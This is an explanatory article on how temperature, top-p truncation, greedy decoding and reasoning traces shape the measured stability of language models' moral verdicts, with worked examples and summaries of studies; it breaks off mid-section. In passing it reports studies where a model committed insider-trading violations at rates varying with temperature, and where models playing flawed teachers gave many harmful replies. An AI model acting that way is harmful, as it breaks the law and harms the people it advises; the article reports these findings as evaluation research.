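# How temperature, decoding and chain-of-thought reasoning affect the measured stability of AI moral verdicts

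## What is a stable moral verdict, and how is one measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these models for moral advice. Researchers who study how models judge right and wrong usually pose a case, record the answer and treat it as a fact about the model. But the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again. How often this happens depends partly on the model and the case, and partly on how the software picks each word and whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

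On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One woman wrote that her eighteen-year-old sister, who had social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception. The shop kept it locked up, so customers had to ask staff for it. The woman refused, told her sister to get it herself, and then asked the forum whether she was to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave her post to seven language models and got four different verdicts. Two models blamed the woman, two blamed her younger sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both.

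Those were different models. Now suppose someone sends the post to a single model ten times and gets these verdicts, in order: younger sister to blame, younger sister, younger sister, nobody, younger sister, younger sister, narrator, younger sister, nobody, younger sister. These answers are invented, but they are a reasonable picture of a model facing a case without an obvious answer. Does this model have a stable verdict?

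### How a model picks its words

A model writes one token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and everything written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the next word will settle whom to blame, and the model gives 60% to "She" (the younger sister), 25% to "Nobody", 10% to "You" (the narrator) and 5% to "Both". The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next step. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. One draw can determine the whole answer because all later probabilities depend on it. After "Nobody", for example, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why nobody is to blame.

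Temperature is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before converting them into the probabilities used to draw the next token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. At 0.5, for example, "She" rises from 60% to about 83% and "You" falls from 10% to about 2%. Temperatures above 1 spread probability more evenly, which gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

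Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. Here it discards "Both" and draws from "She", "Nobody" and "You".

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "She". Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to have the same effect, and *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) states that it makes a model's response completely deterministic. Commercial services do not quite achieve this. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, sent each of 100 moral cases three times to ten model configurations, six of them at temperature zero. The yes-or-no verdict varied across the three runs on zero to seven cases, depending on the configuration, and some variation remained at temperature zero.

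### Verdicts and two kinds of stability

A verdict is the model's final moral judgment on a case, reduced to one of a fixed set of answers. The forum has five: the narrator is to blame, the other person is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. A researcher can instruct the model to choose from this list. If the model answers in free prose, someone has to sort the answers into the categories, which adds its own variation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 free-form answers, with ambiguous ones deliberately over-represented, and agreed on 66% of them. Agreement was 89% when the only question was whether the answer blamed the narrator, and using fewer categories will nearly always make verdicts look more stable.

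The verdict distribution is the share of each verdict that a model would give if asked the same question very many times at fixed settings. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of it. If seven of the ten are "younger sister", the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 93%.

Resampling stability is how often a model repeats its verdict when it is given the identical prompt (the text sent to the model) again. Wording stability is how often the model keeps its verdict when the case is reworded without changing its moral content. A model can score high on either measure and low on the other.

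Suppose the auditor asks for a bare yes or no. The model answers "no" ten times out of ten to "Should the narrator go in and buy it?" and ten times out of ten to "Should the narrator refuse to go in?" Its resampling stability is perfect, but it has advised against both going in and refusing to. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice reversed with the phrasing of the question. 404 Media illustrated the result with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The typical model answers "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it.

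The reverse case is a model whose distribution stays at 70% "younger sister", 20% "nobody" and 10% "narrator" under every wording. Any two of its answers may well differ, but not because of the wording, and its most common verdict over many runs stays the same. Bonagiri and colleagues measured both kinds of variation by asking 500 moral questions five times verbatim and again in five paraphrases. Raising the temperature made the answers to the verbatim questions less alike but barely changed how similar the answers to the paraphrases were.

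### Four measures on ten answers

The simplest measure is the share of answers that give the most common verdict, which is 70% for the ten invented answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used it on healthcare cases, asking 19 model configurations to rate people's responsibility on a five-point scale, ten times per condition. The median share ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 20%, which is too low. If ten answers are drawn at random from five options, the most common one will have an average share of about 38%. The median shares are still well above that.

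Three-run agreement is the share of cases on which three runs of the same prompt all give the same verdict. It requires few runs but is a coarse measure. The first three of the ten invented answers happen to agree, so an auditor who stopped there would have called the case stable. But all three answers match in only 35 of the 120 ways to pick three from the ten, or 29%.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions, such as an original wording and a paraphrase. It normally describes a whole set of cases, and each case contributes the chance that its two answers differ. In the sister case, 23 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten answers disagree, so that chance is 51% when nothing changes between the two conditions.

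Normalized entropy uses the share of every verdict. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the minus sign dropped, divided by the logarithm of the number of possible verdicts. A score of 0 means that the model always gives the same verdict, and 1 means that it gives all of them equally often. For example, if there are five possible verdicts and the model gives three of them with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.802. Dividing by the logarithm of five, 1.609, gives 0.50. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated normalized entropy from fifteen answers to each of 200 cases.

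None of these measures shows how far apart two verdicts are. A change from "younger sister" to "nobody" counts the same as a change from "younger sister" to "narrator", though the narrator is to blame only in the second. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also counted how many flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. When they edited or reframed their cases, 58% of the flips did.

Raw agreement is also misleadingly high for a model that gives nearly the same verdict on everything. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, the small open model Llama 2 7B blamed the narrator in 79% of posts, so two of its runs would often match by chance. They therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Over three runs, Llama 2 scored 0.37 and Claude Haiku scored 0.89.

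### The noise floor

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They phrased the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They concluded that it lacked a firm moral stance, which seems fair. But the study reports no repeated runs of the same prompt, so we can't tell whether the phrasing caused the reversals. The answers might have varied just as much with the wording fixed.

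The missing control is the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts flip when the same prompt is run again. In the invented sister case the floor is 51%, so a paraphrase that flipped the verdict half the time would be no evidence that wording matters. Real floors differ a good deal between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that identical prompts sent days or weeks apart got the same answer 97.5% of the time from Claude Haiku, 98.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% from a model it calls Luna. If a rewording flipped 10% of verdicts, that would be a clear effect on either Claude model, but on Luna it would be below the 14.4% flip rate for identical prompts.

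The noise floor also has to be measured by the same comparison as the flip rate it is set against. In the invented answers, with nothing changed, three runs fail to agree 71% of the time, two runs differ 51% of the time, and a single answer departs from the most common verdict 30% of the time. Any of these could be reported as the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, largely within a noise floor of 4 to 13% depending on the model. Their floor counts every case on which any of three runs differed, but their flip rate compares one answer to the edited case with the majority of three earlier runs, which leaves fewer chances for disagreement. If only two verdicts are in play on a case, the floor that matches their flip rate is between a third and two thirds of the one they report, so some of the 7.5% is probably a real effect of the edits.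 Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is above either floor.

### Reasoning models and reasoning traces

Developers train a reasoning model to work through a question in writing before it answers, and this written work is called the reasoning trace. Reasoning models grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks an ordinary model to go step by step. Many providers now offer reasoning as a setting, so the same model can answer with or without a trace. The setting does not fix how much a model reasons. When Madur switched on light reasoning in five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

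Unlike the explanation that a model often gives after its verdict, a trace can affect the verdict, because the model generates the trace first. If the software samples the trace's tokens, two runs of the same prompt can produce different reasoning and reach either the same verdict or different ones.

### Three things an auditor may want to know

Someone who checks a model's moral consistency may only want to know whether a colleague who sends the same prompt next month will get the same text. That depends largely on settings and record-keeping. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) recommends saving the system fingerprint, a code returned with a response that identifies the configuration that produced it. Reproducible output is weak evidence that a verdict is settled, because greedy decoding returns "She" every time whether the model assigns that token a probability of 51%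 or 99%.

Measuring how a deployed system behaves is a separate task, which requires the settings that users actually get. Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept each model's default settings partly because ordinary users do. A user typically asks once and sees only one of the answers the model could have given, and that answer can influence their judgment. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's advice shifted people's judgments of the trolley problem, yet 80% of the participants said that they would have judged the same way without it.

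A model's moral leaning is a property of its distribution over possible answers. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built a survey to measure how probable each choice is and how uncertain the model is between choices. Where a provider exposes token probabilities, an auditor can read the leaning from them directly. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) did this on a seven-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose token probabilities, so the paper estimated its distribution from 20 answers at temperature 1. A leaning can stay stable while individual answers change. When *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated its prompts, about one in seven of Luna's answers changed, but the model's average stance across all the questions moved by 0.001.

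## How does temperature turn a model's leaning into a verdict?

Temperature acts on the raw scores that a model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary, which engineers call logits. The software turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If z(v) is the score of token v and T is the temperature, the probability of writing v next is

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally.

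*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives an equivalent method. Each probability at temperature 1 is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the sister case, "She" had a probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6 becomes 0.36. The four squared probabilities add up to 0.435, and dividing 0.36 by 0.435 gives the 83% from earlier.

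### One margin at several temperatures

Suppose an auditor asks for a bare verdict, A or B, and the model puts practically all its probability on those two tokens. The margin, m, is the score of A minus the score of B. With only two options the softmax reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

At temperature 1, a weak leaning with a margin of 0.5 makes A about 1.65 times as likely as B, and a margin of 5 makes A about 148 times as likely. The table shows how often a model with each margin answers A, and how often two runs of the same prompt agree. Two runs agree when both give A or both give B, which has probability P(A)² + P(B)².

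| Temperature | Margin 0.5: answers A | Margin 0.5: two runs agree | Margin 5: answers A | Margin 5: two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 53% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 56% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 86% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the columns for the weak leaning, the model's answers go from nearly random to almost perfectly consistent as the temperature falls. Its scores are the same in every row, so temperature changes only how consistently the answers show the leaning. The clear case looks stable at all of these temperatures, and its agreement drops to 86% only at a temperature of 2.

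The formula contains m and T only as the ratio m/T. A margin of 0.5 at temperature 0.1 therefore gives the same proportions of answers as a margin of 5 at temperature 1. If an auditor reports 99% agreement without the temperature, readers can learn almost nothing about how strongly the model leans.

Repeated runs don't help much in measuring how strongly a model leans if the temperature is low. Suppose the auditor sends the prompt ten times and gets A every time. At temperature 1, a model with a margin of 0.5 would do this less than 1% of the time, so the auditor can reasonably rule out a leaning that weak. At temperature 0.1, the same model would do it about 94% of the time.

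Low temperature makes it easier to detect a rewording that changes which answer the model prefers. If a rewording lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.3, the share of A at temperature 1 falls from 55% to 43%. Single answers to the two wordings will differ 51% of the time, but two answers to the original wording already differ 50% of the time, so a comparison of single answers would miss the effect. At temperature 0.1 the share of A falls from 88% to 5%, and the flip rate between wordings is 84% against a noise floor of 21%. However, this makes a small shift look like a reversal of principle. Low temperature also hides shifts of the same size that don't cross the tie. A drop in the margin from 1.0 to 0.5 lowers the share of A from 73% to 62% at temperature 1, but its effect almost disappears at temperature 0.1.

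*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found this pattern in real models at temperature 1. A model's answers to opposite phrasings of a dilemma agreed when it had a clear stance but differed widely when it was near a tie. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to have almost no such bias on average, but only three dilemmas were near a tie for it. In the fitted model, the near-zero average comes from two large biases in opposite directions, one towards the word "no" and one towards whichever option came first.

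### A large margin is not always a strong conviction

The same study gives a reason not to read the margin as the strength of a moral view. It measured each model's stance on a graded scale from −1 to 1, separately from the forced yes-or-no verdicts, and then fitted how sharply the verdict switches as the stance crosses zero. With the temperature fixed at 1, the fitted width of that switch ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models and types of question. Leaving aside the effects of phrasing, a stance of 0.1 (barely off neutral) would produce the favoured verdict 97% of the time at the narrowest width and 53% of the time at the widest. A model can therefore give the same verdict almost every time on a question where its graded stance is close to neutral.

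The margin may also come from something with no moral content, such as the order of the options. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), models played matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the payoffs gave the matching player no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4, reasoning before each answer at temperature 1, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Someone who ran only one ordering of the options would have measured perfect resampling stability and might have inferred a firm preference. Foster detected the order effect by swapping the options.

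### When an explanation comes before the verdict

So far the verdict has been a single token. Usually, though, a model writes an explanation or a reasoning trace first, and each possible text can lead to a different verdict. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over all the texts that could come before it:

P(verdict) = Σ P(text) × P(verdict given that text)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and temperature acts on each of these separately. At each step, the software raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1 (*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, 2026). This procedure does not add up the probabilities of texts that end in the same verdict.

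In the case of the woman who refused to buy her sister's emergency contraception, the model might have to say whether the refusal was wrong or permissible, and its explanation might open in one of three ways. With probability 0.4, it begins with the sister's social anxiety and concludes that the refusal was wrong. With probability 0.3, it begins by noting that the sister is an adult, and with probability 0.3, it begins by saying that nobody owes anyone an errand. Both of these openings lead to "permissible". To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the opening determines everything that follows.

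If a model's likeliest opening has probability 0.4 and leads to "wrong", and two others have probability 0.3 each and lead to "permissible", greedy decoding gives "wrong" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "permissible" 60% of the time. At a temperature T between 0 and 1, the share of "wrong" verdicts is 0.4^(1/T) / (0.4^(1/T) + 2 × 0.3^(1/T)).

| Setting | "Wrong" | "Permissible" | Two runs agree |
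|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 43% | 57% | 51% |
| Temperature 0.415 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 56% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

As the temperature falls, the majority verdict switches from "permissible" to "wrong" near 0.41, where the two openings for "permissible" have the same combined probability as the one for "wrong". An auditor who lowers the temperature below this point to get steadier answers would also get the opposite answer. Between 1 and 0.41, the choice of opening becomes more predictable, but agreement between verdicts falls from 52% to 50% because the two verdicts become equally likely.

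This can't happen with two single-token verdicts, because the same verdict leads at every temperature. So if an audit finds that the majority verdict changes with temperature, by more than chance would explain, the verdict must depend on more than one margin. Usually this is because it depends on text the model wrote beforehand, but it can also be because several answers count as the same verdict. A model that answers "wrong" 40% of the time, "acceptable" 30% and "permissible" 30% produces exactly the pattern in the table if the auditor counts the last two as one verdict.

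Some evidence suggests that temperature matters this much in practice. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran a published insider-trading scenario 300 times at each temperature and found that temperature changed one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to take part at every setting, as models with a very large margin would. However, the result does not establish that the majority switched for the reason in the example, because raising the temperature makes any rare response more common, and that alone could account for much of a rise.

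The arithmetic applies whenever different openings lead to different conclusions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) shows that they do on ordinary reasoning problems. The paper had models continue from several alternative opening tokens instead of only the likeliest one, then chose the path whose final answer had the highest confidence. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 34.8% under greedy decoding to 63.2%. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the accuracy gain does not carry over to them, but greedy decoding still follows only one path and doesn't show where the others would have ended.

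### Temperature zero does not find the model's likeliest answer

When a verdict is a single token, the greedy answer at temperature zero is the model's most probable answer, which might be a reason to give it more weight than other answers. For longer answers, this can fail to hold in two ways.

One failure appears in the example above, where the opening about social anxiety gives the most probable single text, at 40%, but the less probable verdict. The other is that greedy decoding may not find the most probable text. Aboulalaâ calls it myopic because it maximizes the probability of the next token regardless of what that token leads to.

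Suppose a model opens with "It depends" 60% of the time and with "No" 40% of the time. "It depends" has ten equally likely continuations and "No" has only one, so each complete text starting with "It depends" has a probability of 6%, while the one starting with "No" has 40%. Greedy decoding still produces "It depends", and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its share to 69%. If the same temperature could be applied to complete texts instead, by squaring their probabilities and rescaling, the share of "It depends" would fall to 18%.

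*Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (2025) proves that sampling at low temperature is not generally the same as sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Low-temperature sampling favours tokens that lead to several low-probability completions. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) constructs a case with two-token texts in which the two methods choose almost entirely different outputs. The gap can also be modest, as in a small numerical example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where a temperature of 0.5 leaves 30.8% of the probability on answers that begin with an uncertain token, while sharpening whole answers leaves 21.3%.

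The longer the text, the less likely sampling is to follow the greedy path. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of 50 steps, the chance that sampling at temperature 1 follows the greedy path throughout is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Many other paths may well lead to the same verdict, in which case the greedy answer is representative, but the auditor has to sample some of them to find out.

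### Why a steady verdict at temperature zero is weak evidence

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, however small its lead. Identical answers at low temperature therefore do little to distinguish a strong leaning from a slight one.

Lowering the temperature can directly raise a model's stability score. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) defines moral robustness as one divided by the average spread of a model's repeated ratings, so any model's score goes to infinity as the temperature goes to zero. Its main results use a temperature of 0.1, where differences between models are still measurable.

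*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the stronger claim that greedy decoding collapses all the reasoning a model could produce into one brittle path, and that results on classification tasks look stable until someone paraphrases the input. The first part is true by definition, but the second is empirical and will depend on the size of the model's margins. A model with large margins under every wording will look stable with or without paraphrasing.

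A greedy verdict shows which side the model finds more probable when the verdict is a single token, but if the model writes an explanation first, it shows only the verdict that followed that particular explanation. The small variation in commercial services' verdicts at temperature zero has separate causes.

### What top-p adds

Top-p truncation turns a high probability into certainty. With top-p at 0.9, the software discards B whenever A alone has a probability of 90% or more, so the model answers A every time. At temperature 1, this happens when A's logit exceeds B's by more than about 2.2. If A's probability is 89.9%, B remains possible and two runs agree only 82% of the time, whereas at 90.1% they always agree.

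At a low temperature, truncation can make even much weaker leanings look unanimous. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature first, then truncation. For the margin of 0.5, a temperature of 0.2 raises A to 92%, and top-p at 0.9 then removes B, which raises agreement from 86% to 100%. If software truncated first, A would still be at 62%, so both verdicts would remain and agreement would be 86% after the temperature was applied. Two services that list identical settings could therefore produce different stability scores.

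Truncation can also change the majority verdict. In the three-opening example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.6 keeps the opening that leads to "wrong" but only one of the two that lead to "permissible", so the share of "wrong" verdicts rises from 40% to 57%. Top-p values of 0.9 or 0.95 are more common and cut less, but in a long trace they apply at every token.

Providers truncate because implausible tokens, though rare at each step, are likely to appear somewhere in a long output. Aboulalaâ supposes that they hold about 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens the model would then be almost certain to write at least one, and everything afterwards would build on it. Even so, Aboulalaâ recommends sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation for studying the model's own distribution, since no other rule reproduces it exactly. Foster did this with the open models, setting top-p to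 one and switching off top-k truncation (which keeps a fixed number of tokens). Stray tokens hardly matter for a one-word verdict, but they might for a long trace, and the auditor has to decide whether to count a verdict that follows a garbled sentence.

### When token probabilities can replace repeated runs

If the verdict is the first token of the answer, an auditor can read P(A) directly from the token probabilities of a single run. Estimating a share of 62% by sampling, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, would take about 360 runs. The margin is the logarithm of P(A)/P(B) at temperature 1, and from it the auditor can calculate the stability at every other temperature.

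Costa and colleagues asked each model, under 100 personas, to answer 30 questions from a standard moral values questionnaire with a rating from 0 to 5. Repeated sampling took 30,000 requests per model. Reading the probabilities of the six digits takes 3,000, one for each combination of persona and question. Services that allow this return log probabilities rather than raw scores, but the softmax gives the same result from either.

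Several checks suggest that the shortcut works for answers from a fixed list. On multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely tracked the shares from repeated generation. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared first-token probabilities with repeated answers from open models on moral dilemmas. It estimated the sampling temperature from the repeated answers and got 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen, when the true setting was 1.

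The shortcut fails if the answer takes more than one token. The answer "not wrong" starts with "not", and the probability of that token may include quite different sentences. Numbers have the same problem, since the digit "2" can be a complete answer or the start of "20". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) multiplied the probabilities of successive digits and counted a single digit as complete only if the model would stop there. This is manageable for short answers, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that covering 300 airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for each distribution.

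Missing tokens are another problem, because most services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* excludes any case where the valid answers among the top five tokens have a combined probability below 0.90. Costa and colleagues had the top 20 tokens from OpenAI and gave any missing digit the lowest probability on the list, which slightly overstates the model's uncertainty. Refusals can also take up some of the first-token probability. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked for "yes" or "no" and sometimes got "As", the start of "As an AI model I cannot". An auditor should report the share that goes to refusals and not simply rescale the remaining probabilities.

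The most important limit is that the shortcut works only when the verdict comes first. If a model writes a trace and then gives "permissible" a probability of 99%, that figure is the probability of the verdict given that one trace. Another trace might end with "wrong" at 99%, and an auditor could not tell this from the final token of a single run. To estimate the verdict's overall probability, summed over traces, the auditor has to generate many traces. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* did this for GPT-5, whose reasoning the researchers could not turn off, by asking each question repeatedly at the default temperature of 1 and counting the answers.

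The percentages a model states for itself don't reliably match the choices it makes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* compared the distributions that Llama 3.3 70B described with its choices, and the two differed widely at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. Similarly, Foster found that none of the models could reliably choose an option with a given probability without a tool that supplied random numbers. If a model answers "permissible" in 60% of runs, that figure therefore describes its behaviour under one prompt and one set of decoding settings, rather than a report that it is 60% confident.

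## What happened when researchers varied the temperature on moral questions?

If a verdict depends on a single margin, lowering the temperature should make repeated verdicts agree more often, and the gain should be largest on cases near a tie. Six groups of researchers have varied the temperature while giving moral questions to language models. Three concluded that temperature matters little, but another found that changing it moved a model's rate of misconduct by 48 percentage points.

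### Two experiments from 2024

Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2024 that raising the temperature made answers to a repeated question less alike, but hardly changed how alike the answers were across five paraphrases of it. They concluded that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model, and that changing the sampling settings cannot fix inconsistency.

Their score, SaGE, compares texts rather than verdicts, so two answers that reach the same verdict for different reasons would lower it. For each answer, a language model writes a rule of thumb that the answer seems to follow, such as "you should help family members in need". Software converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how close the five rules are. SaGE correlated at 0.59 with human judgments of whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, so it accounts for about a third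 of the variation in those judgments.

Even so, the margin calculation predicts the flat result for paraphrases. Suppose three of the five paraphrases give a model a margin of 1 towards "wrong", and the other two give it a margin of 1 towards "permissible". At a temperature of 0.1, the model repeats its verdict on a given paraphrase almost every time, and at 1 it does so 61% of the time. Answers to two different paraphrases agree 40% of the time at 0.1 and 48% of the time at 1. Temperature has a large effect on resampling stability in this example and a small one on agreement across wordings, because most of the disagreement between paraphrases comes from the difference in wording.

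The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an auditor cannot make a model consistent across wordings by turning down the temperature. Changing the prompt did more, raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.44 to 0.55 when the researchers told it which rule of thumb to follow. The size of the temperature effect is hard to compare with later work because the paper presents those results only as a chart and its text doesn't name the model.

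In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared the choices models made at different temperatures. They assembled 472 scenarios in Chinese, each with two mutually exclusive options. In one, a divorced mother cannot afford treatment for her seriously ill child and could get it free by entering a sham marriage with a foreigner. ChatGLM2-6B, Ernie-Bot-turbo, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo each chose an option and rated the firmness of the choice from 1 to 3. The researchers repeated the test at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then counted how often the answers at each pair of temperatures matched.

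Each model's choices at any two temperatures matched on at least 79% of scenarios. Liu and colleagues concluded that temperature does not substantially influence which option a model selects, but discernibly affects how firmly it selects it. Whether they are right depends on how often the answers would have matched with the temperature unchanged. The table adds two estimates of that rate, calculated from other figures in the paper.

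| Model | Choice: lowest match between two temperatures | Choice: estimated match between two runs at one temperature | Firmness: lowest match between two temperatures | Firmness: match expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 79% | 71% | 66% | 40% |
| Ernie | 97% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini | 88% | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 93% | 65% | 50% |

The estimate for choices comes from an experiment in which researchers asked each model the questions three times, apparently at its usual temperature of 0.9 or 0.95. GPT-3.5 gave the same choice all three times on 89% of scenarios. When three answers to a two-option question disagree, they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differ. Two runs therefore differ two thirds as often as three runs disagree. For GPT-3.5, that is two thirds of 11%, or about 7% of scenarios.

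GPT-3.5's choices changed about as much when the temperature changed as when it stayed the same. For both GPT-3.5 and Gemini, answers matched least between temperatures 0.75 and 1, the two most random settings. If raising the temperature had systematically changed which option the models preferred, answers at 0 and 1 should have differed most. ChatGLM's figures are inconsistent, because its answers matched less often when the temperature stayed the same than when it changed. Something other than temperature must have differed between the two experiments.

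The firmness scores need a different check, because some models used only a small part of the scale. Ernie rated 97% of its choices 2, so two of its ratings picked at random would match 94% of the time, and its steadiness therefore shows very little. Gemini's lowest figure is below what chance would give. GPT-3.5's results are more informative because it divided its ratings almost evenly between 2 and 3. Its ratings at temperature 0 matched those at 0.25 on 88% of scenarios, but matched those at 1 on only 68%.

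### Two scores that leave out repeated verdicts

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, ran ten models at temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the results at 1 because the models performed better there. The score measures something specific, so better performance at 1 isn't necessarily a reason to test moral judgment at that temperature.

The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole" forum, each with about 32 human judgments, and collected the same number of verdicts on each dilemma from each model. The score is the gap between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people call it acceptable, a model has no gap only if it says so 60% of the time, so two of its answers picked at random will disagree 48% of the time. A model that always gives the same verdict has a gap of 0.4 or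 0.6.

The score therefore penalizes stability wherever people disagree. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to a dilemma nearly every time, so it cannot match a divided public, whichever verdict it favors. The improvement at temperature 1 suggests that the models give some probability to the minority verdict, but it does not show that their verdicts are steadier or better at that setting.

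Human consensus in the dataset runs fairly evenly from a bare majority to unanimity, so a model that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25. So would a model that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time on every dilemma. The GPT models, which matched people best, also scored 0.25 at temperature 1. Pooling the answers of all the models lowered the gap to 0.22. On the most contested dilemmas, the GPT models' gap was about 0.34. A model that always gave the same answer to a dilemma would have scored nearly 0.5 there, so the GPT models heavily favored one verdict even at temperature 1.

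Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas from school life, such as a conflict between a pupil's confidence and the school's rules. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of three levels of moral development taken from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People reason from punishment and self-interest at level 1, from social rules at level 2, and from general ethical principles at level 3. Temperature had only a modest effect on a model's score, which is the average level of its answers.

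This score cannot detect most changes of verdict. One answer might keep the pupil's secret to respect the pupil's autonomy, and another might reveal it to protect the pupil's welfare. Both could count as level 3, so a model that switched between them would look stable.

The study also found that temperature had little influence on the models' answers to personality questionnaires, but its scoring method made this result likely. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only the most common rating, so temperature affected the score only if it changed that rating. A model that answered 4 six times and 5 four times would get the same score as one that answered 4 all ten times.

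Temperature did matter for some models in another test, where they were prompted to play a teacher with a flaw such as laziness or offensiveness. The experts counted harmful replies. Some models gave fewer at higher temperatures, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 gave many at every temperature, and a few models' rates rose and fell erratically. Each model answered 100 prompts per temperature, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and part of the erratic movement may be chance.

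Switching on reasoning mode in Qwen3-235B had a larger effect. At temperature zero, it raised the average level of moral reasoning from 2.68 to 2.81, equivalent to about 11 of the 88 answers moving up one level, and raised the share of harmful replies from 68% to 89%. The rise in level is only about two standard errors and rests on one answer per dilemma, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the rise in harmful replies. For several models, the language of the dilemmas mattered more than either setting. DeepSeek-V3, for example, averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese.

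### Does the ranking of models depend on the temperature?

An auditor may care more about which of two models is more stable than about exactly how stable each one is. If the ranking were the same at every temperature, any setting would do for comparing them. Costa and colleagues used their persona experiment, in which models rated moral statements from 0 to 5 while playing assigned characters, to examine whether the ranking changes with temperature.

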